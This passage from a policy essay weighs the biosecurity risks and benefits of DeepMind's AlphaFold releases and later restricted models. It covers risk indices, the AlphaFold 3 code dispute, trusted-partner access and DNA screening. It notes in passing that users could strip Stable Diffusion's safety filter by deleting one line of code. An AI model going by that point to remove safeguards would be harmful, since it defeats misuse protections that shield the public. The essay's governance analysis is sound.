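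Even for large attacks, the five and a half years since the launch are too short a period to rule out a horrifying rate. If AlphaFold led to one such attack every ten years on average, there would still be a better than even chance of having seen none so far.

### Use and benefits

In July 2022, DeepMind reported that about 500,000 researchers had used the database. EMBL-EBI reported over three million people in more than 190 countries when it updated the database to match a 2025 catalogue of protein sequences. This is roughly a sixfold increase, though "people" may be a looser category than "researchers". The figures cover only the database, so they don't measure how many people have run the code. The AlphaFold Database's website now offers over 260 million predictions and groups some of them by theme. In line with Birney's argument, it presents one collection, on viruses with pandemic potential,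 as a resource for work on vaccines and antiviral drugs.

One of the best-documented health benefits is in malaria research. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Matthew Higgins's team at Oxford had spent years studying Pfs48/45, a protein on the parasite's surface and a promising target for a vaccine that would block transmission, but their X-ray images were too blurred to show its shape. Google DeepMind reports that the team used AlphaFold's prediction as a guide to work out the first full-length structure and show where transmission-blocking antibodies attach. Higgins told reporters that this had allowed the team to begin testing new vaccines.

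Higgins's team's use of AlphaFold is a real benefit, but a weak argument for open release in particular. TIME writes that DeepMind gave the team access, and a company can do that for selected researchers while keeping the weights private. The case for openness rests more on the many users DeepMind would never have thought to select.

### Systematic assessments

Three large assessments have examined AI and biological risk more systematically, though none of them set out to measure AlphaFold's own effect.

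The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025) comes from RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers searched for tools in eight categories, chose 57 advanced ones and scored each on its misusable capabilities, maturity and availability. Chan and colleagues put the number of tools found at 1,107, while Zakaria's RAND presentation *Global Risk Index* (2026) gives 1,131. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber".

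Eight of the 13 tools classed as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open source. The researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers do not seem to have been restricting the riskier tools more. Openness is less common across the field as a whole, at least for weights. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the share of models with open weights at about 23%.

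The Index doesn't settle how risky AlphaFold is. Its categories include protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties, but none is for structure prediction alone. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not name the 57 tools. Neither the eight open "Red" tools nor AlphaFold's absence from a published list can therefore be used as evidence of how risky AlphaFold is.

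*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 National Academies report, found that AI tools could already design molecules such as toxins, though the harm would probably be limited to a local scale. The tools had limited ability to help make existing pathogens more virulent, and none could design a virus from scratch. The report classes AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold as predictive models and contrasts them with generative tools such as RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. The two kinds overlap, since RFdiffusion was built by combining RoseTTAFold's structure prediction with a generative method.

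The committee agreed with DeepMind's experts about practical barriers, finding that physically producing an agent remained a bottleneck whatever the AI models could do. It also stressed that its study was not a formal risk assessment, which would have to consider people's intentions as well as the tools' capabilities. One of its co-chairs, Lynda Stuart, was a former executive director of the Institute for Protein Design, which developed RoseTTAFold, so she knew the tools well but was not a complete outsider.

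Part of the study was soon outdated. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since used AI to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, based on a known virus, and that 16 of them worked. These viruses are far from a new human pathogen, and no published study has shown AI designing one from start to finish. The committee had expected such changes and recommended an "if-then" approach, in which agencies decide in advance which new datasets or abilities should trigger a fresh assessment. DeepMind has not published any such triggers from its own experts.

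The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing research with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, so its main findings don't transfer directly to a specialised structure predictor like AlphaFold. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This matters for AlphaFold mainly because of the other steps needed to develop a weapon. If a chatbot helped a novice past one of the practical barriers in those steps, it would weaken the third premise of the 2021 argument, even if AlphaFold itself had not changed.

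## How later releases differed and whether the 2021 approach is a precedent

At the July 2022 briefing where he defended the release of AlphaFold, Hassabis also warned against treating open release as a general rule. "Open-sourcing isn't some sort of panacea," he said, according to TIME. He thought it was great when possible, but he expected that the risks would often be too high and that researchers would then have to consider other ways of giving people access. Researchers at a drug discovery company had recently reported one such risk. With small changes, their software could be used to design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX.

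In 2021, DeepMind consulted outside experts before the release and let anybody download the results. Other developers might copy both practices, but a company can easily do one without the other. In its later biology releases, DeepMind mostly kept the consultation and dropped the unrestricted download.

| Release | What outsiders got | What the company kept back | Outside advice | Published reasoning on risk |
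|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, July 2021 | Code, weights, predictions | Nothing it now attributes to safety | More than 30 experts | A short account 14 months later |
| AlphaMissense, September 2023 | Code, predictions for human proteins | Weights | One unnamed biosafety expert | A phrase in the paper |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Free server, pseudocode | Code and weights, until November 2024 | More than 50 experts since AlphaFold began | A seven-page document on the same day |
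| Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine, February 2026 | Technical report | The engine | None mentioned | None on access |

### AlphaMissense and the missing weights

AlphaMissense predicts whether swapping one amino acid for another in a human protein is likely to cause disease. Google DeepMind (the company's name since 2023) made it by training AlphaFold further on genetic variants, treating those common in humans and closely related primates as harmless and those nobody had seen as harmful. The launch post, *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), reports that the model sorted 89% of the 71 million possible variants into likely harmful or likely benign. The company published those predictions, the code, and scores for 216 million single amino acid substitutions.

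Google DeepMind did not publish the weights for AlphaMissense. The launch post doesn't mention this, but the code's documentation, Google DeepMind's *AlphaMissense*, lists the weights as not provided and warns that the code therefore cannot be used to make new predictions. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, quotes the paper in Science as saying that parts of the model were withheld to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". He adds, citing MIT Technology Review, that DeepMind's responsible AI team and an anonymous outside biosafety expert assessed the decision.

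That phrase does not specify the danger. The published scores cover only human proteins, and the company was probably worried that someone with the weights might be able to score changes to other proteins. Doctors and geneticists lost little, because they could look up any human variant they needed.

AlphaMissense is the clearest case of a safety restriction among these releases, partly because its commercial restriction was lifted separately. The predictions were at first for non-commercial use only. Google DeepMind removed that limit in March 2024 but kept the weights private. If the company had been protecting a product, it would have had less reason to treat the predictions and the weights differently.

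### AlphaFold 3 on a server

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced on 8 May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. Scientists could use it free for non-commercial work on a website, AlphaFold Server. Users could submit 10 requests a day at first and 20 later, and could choose small molecules only from a fixed list. The server was close to the interface that Hassabis had considered and dropped in 2021.

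Google DeepMind explained its reasoning about AlphaFold 3 much better than it had in 2021, and published the explanation on launch day. An internal team worked with outside experts on an ethics and safety assessment, estimating how likely each risk and benefit was and how much it would matter. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the assessment. Staff also compared AlphaFold 3 with what people could already get, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, which holds structures from viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that the model did not materially add to the risk.

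Google DeepMind writes that it consulted more than 50 experts "over the course of the AlphaFold development life cycle", in fields ranging from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. That total therefore probably includes the 30 or so from the first consultation, so Fortune's report that the company consulted 50 for AlphaFold 3 probably overstated the new effort. Google DeepMind again did not name the experts or say how many worked in each field.

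The company also began blocking a small number of viral protein sequences on the server. It wanted to find out how well such filters work, and how often they stop legitimate research, before a riskier model made them necessary. It did not think AlphaFold 3 was dangerous enough to need them. Nobody could have run this trial on the 2021 release, because people who have a model's code and weights can remove a filter. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator whose safety filter users could disable by deleting one line of code.

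### The dispute over the code

Many scientists were furious about the server. Nature had published the AlphaFold 3 paper without code, although its policy asks authors to share code promptly. The paper instead included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer would have to turn into a working program. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to the journal's editors by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, estimated that this would take months. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

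The letter's case for open science rests on what happened after 2021. Other researchers extended AlphaFold's code to predict how proteins assemble and to design new ones, and ran it on a scale that no public server allows. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University said in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* that people had also learned a lot by studying where AlphaFold fails, which they can't do without the weights. His group's version, OpenFold, could still predict the rough shape of one common protein structure, the beta sheet, after training only on another, the alpha helix.

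This is a strong argument about science, but Wankowicz and colleagues don't discuss misuse. They credit the open code with advances in protein design, the indirect effect that worries biosecurity researchers. Their letter is some evidence that publishing AlphaFold's code and weights, not only the method, helped people build design tools. Their complaint about peer review is easier to address, because Nature could have insisted that Dunbrack get confidential access to the program, whatever the company then released to the public.

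Three explanations for the missing code circulated, and they are hard to reconcile. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science research, gave Nature's news team a commercial one in an interview. As Johnson quotes him, the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs for itself and with pharmaceutical companies.

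Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs many factors when it decides about code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, 2024). She was describing general policy and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case, but readers could easily take it that way, and Johnson did. John Jumper, who had led the work on AlphaFold, reportedly told the press that the benefits of AlphaFold 3 far outweighed its marginal biosecurity risks.

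Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science who had endorsed the letter, disputed this explanation, pointing out that DeepMind had never given biosecurity as its reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. With AlphaMissense, the company had stated its safety concern in the paper and still published the code. He argued that if AlphaFold 3 was dangerous, Nature should have required DeepMind to do the same, and he compared publishing the code to handing over a recipe instead of a cake.

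Johnson's argument about motives is convincing, but his remedy is weaker. Code without weights lets reviewers check how a program works, but they would have to retrain it to test its predictions, which he admits is long and expensive. A sceptical graduate student probably couldn't do that, though a well-funded laboratory could. AlQuraishi would also have nothing to study until somebody had paid for the training.

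By 16 May, eight days after publication, the company had given way and promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 under a licence that forbids commercial use. People who want the weights must fill in a form, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, which states that access is at Google's "sole discretion" and that the weights must come directly from Google. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, only non-commercial organisations may use them, including universities, charities, news organisations and government bodies.

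### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Outsiders can't be sure why DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3, but the terms exclude drug companies and admit universities. A chemist at a drug company is no more likely to be a terrorist than one at a university, so the rule makes very little sense as a defense against attacks, though it does make sense as a way to protect Isomorphic Labs. The server's daily limit was not much of a safeguard either. A Retraction Watch reader calculated that a dozen students with accounts could run about 7,000 structures a month.

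Some restrictions serve both commercial and safety purposes. The server did not accept new small molecules, which stopped rival companies from using it to design drugs and would also have hindered someone designing a poison. The request form for the weights lets Google turn away suspicious applicants as well as competitors.

The timing also suggests that safety was not why Google DeepMind withheld the weights in May, because it changed its plans within days of the letter. A petition doesn't make a model any safer, so it shouldn't persuade a company to release weights it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind may have always intended to release the weights to academics eventually, but in that case safety was still not its reason for withholding them in May.

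Along with Kohli's remark and the company's own finding of no material added risk, this makes the commercial explanation for AlphaFold 3's restrictions the much more likely one. The restrictions may still have been useful, since a company can monitor a server whatever its motives for running one. But such protection may last only as long as it suits the business. It also depends on nobody else building an equivalent, and by October 2025 Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* was describing an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3.

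Google DeepMind has since used similar terms for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts what stretches of DNA do. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (Google DeepMind, 2025) make the weights free only to non-commercial organisations. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the AlphaGenome Atlas was free for non-commercial use and that paid access for businesses would follow. A willingness to sell access suggests that danger was not the main reason for withholding it, although a company does know who its paying customers are.

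### Access for trusted partners in 2026

The most restricted system in this family is IsoDDE, a drug design engine that Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February with a technical report. The company reports that the engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a test of how proteins bind small molecules. It also predicts how strongly a molecule will bind, and can find pockets on a protein from the sequence alone. Isomorphic's own drug designers use it every day, but in the announcement the company offers no server, code or weights to anyone else. When it raised money in May to scale up the engine, Isomorphic Labs (2026) again described its use in "internal programs".

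IsoDDE is closer than AlphaFold to the kind of drug discovery software that Birney considered riskier in 2022, so there is a decent safety case for keeping it private. It is also the company's main asset, which is a commercial reason to keep it private. Neither reason appears in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety influenced the decision.

Others can benefit from the engine by one route, a unit that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs describe in their bioresilience programme of July 2026. During a new outbreak, the unit would use the engine to design medicines and other countermeasures for governments and non-profit organisations. Google DeepMind is also giving "trusted partners" access to some of its models and agents. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) names one partner, the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which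 plans to use AlphaFold 3 to design antibodies against the whole filovirus family.

The companies also set out a four-step safety process for "models, like Gemini", Google's general-purpose AI. Staff first work out who might misuse a model and what currently stops them. They then use expert attackers and randomised trials to test whether the model would help those people. The third step is to add safeguards, and the fourth is to monitor how people use the model. The wording leaves it unclear whether the process covers specialised biology models such as AlphaFold 3. A developer can't monitor use once people download the weights, so it can't follow the fourth step and also release them the way DeepMind did in 2021.

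Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*) that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without adequate safeguards, and that none had reached it yet. This is more of a commitment than anything DeepMind has described from 2021. But the company's framework treats access for trusted partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment, so the protection it offers depends heavily on which partners the company trusts.

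Selecting partners lets the company know who has access and revoke it. But it again raises the first experts' worry about fairness between fields, because a large American laboratory is much easier to find and vet than a small group working on a neglected parasite.

### Consultation and the alternatives to it

The best argument for copying DeepMind's consultation is that it was cheap and early. According to Google DeepMind, only a handful of people were discussing AI and biosecurity in 2020. A company that asks outsiders at that stage may learn about problems its engineers would not have thought of, as DeepMind did with its low-confidence predictions. A developer can also consult experts first without limiting its choice of how to release.

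But the company chooses the advisers, frames the questions and makes the decision, and in 2021 it published too little for anyone else to check the result. Another developer could hold a few friendly conversations and claim to have followed DeepMind's example. The AlphaFold 3 document is a better precedent because critics can at least dispute its comparison with existing tools.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) recommends an external, independent evaluation before release, which is more demanding than DeepMind's consultation. The recommendation is mainly about large general-purpose models, but it also applies to AlphaFold. Evaluators would have measured AlphaFold's effects instead of asking experts to predict them, as DeepMind did. For example, they could have given one group AlphaFold and another the older tools, then compared how well the groups did on a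 harmless task that resembles a step in a weapons project. They could also have tested whether any safeguards held up.

Such a test would have been better evidence than opinion, but it would not have settled the question. Somebody would still have had to decide how much improvement is too much, and Moulange and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on which abilities make a biological tool dangerous. A test in 2021 also couldn't have included the chatbots of 2026. Sandbrink calls many of the risks speculative and does not argue for closing everything. He accepts that open weights help research and sometimes help people understand risks, and he warns that exclusive access could entrench inequality. He wants developers and governments to gather evidence on when the dangers of openness outweigh its benefits.

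Moulange and colleagues list 25 measures for governments and developers and consider seven especially promising, including tests for dangerous abilities, checks on users' identities, and "structured access", which usually means running a model in the cloud for approved users. They say that fully open weights are incompatible with structured access and identity checks. They also classify AlphaFold as a biological design tool, a label Google DeepMind rejects. By their definition, the 2021 release gave up some of the safeguards they consider most promising for a tool of the kind they want to govern.

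Moulange and colleagues themselves estimate that training RoseTTAFold, AlphaFold's rival from 2021, would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. When a university group can build a substitute for that little, a company that keeps its weights private gains some time but not much control. Cloud hosting is also expensive for small laboratories, so they want governments to pay for shared infrastructure. They describe their proposals as theoretical and in need of testing.

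One of their less demanding proposals would have helped in both 2021 and 2024. Developers would publish a statement with each model explaining why they think its release is safe, and journals could require it for publication. Nature could then have cited the company's stated reasons for withholding the code, and Skipper would not have needed to mention biosecurity in general terms.

Neither Sandbrink nor Moulange and colleagues discuss DeepMind's 2021 consultation. Johnson comes closest. He mentions the 50 experts in the AlphaFold 3 press release, but calls this only "semi-relevant" to whether biosecurity was the reason for the missing code.

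Protein designers have tried to govern themselves. The Institute for Protein Design held a summit on AI safety in 2023, and in 2024 more than 170 scientists who lead research teams signed voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The signatories included David Baker, whose group released RoseTTAFold.

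The promise about DNA screening is sensible because it applies when a computer design is made into a physical substance, whichever model produced the design and whether or not that model's weights are public. Researchers who want open models and those who want restricted ones can both agree to it. Sandbrink also favours screening, as do Moulange and colleagues, and Google DeepMind now supports an American bill to make it mandatory.

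People who intend harm don't sign pledges, and they can still buy from a supplier that skips screening. The White House policy of November 2026 gives the purchasing rule some force, but only for laboratories with federal life sciences funding. Neither promise would have changed what DeepMind published in 2021, because a scientist can keep both and still put a model's weights online.
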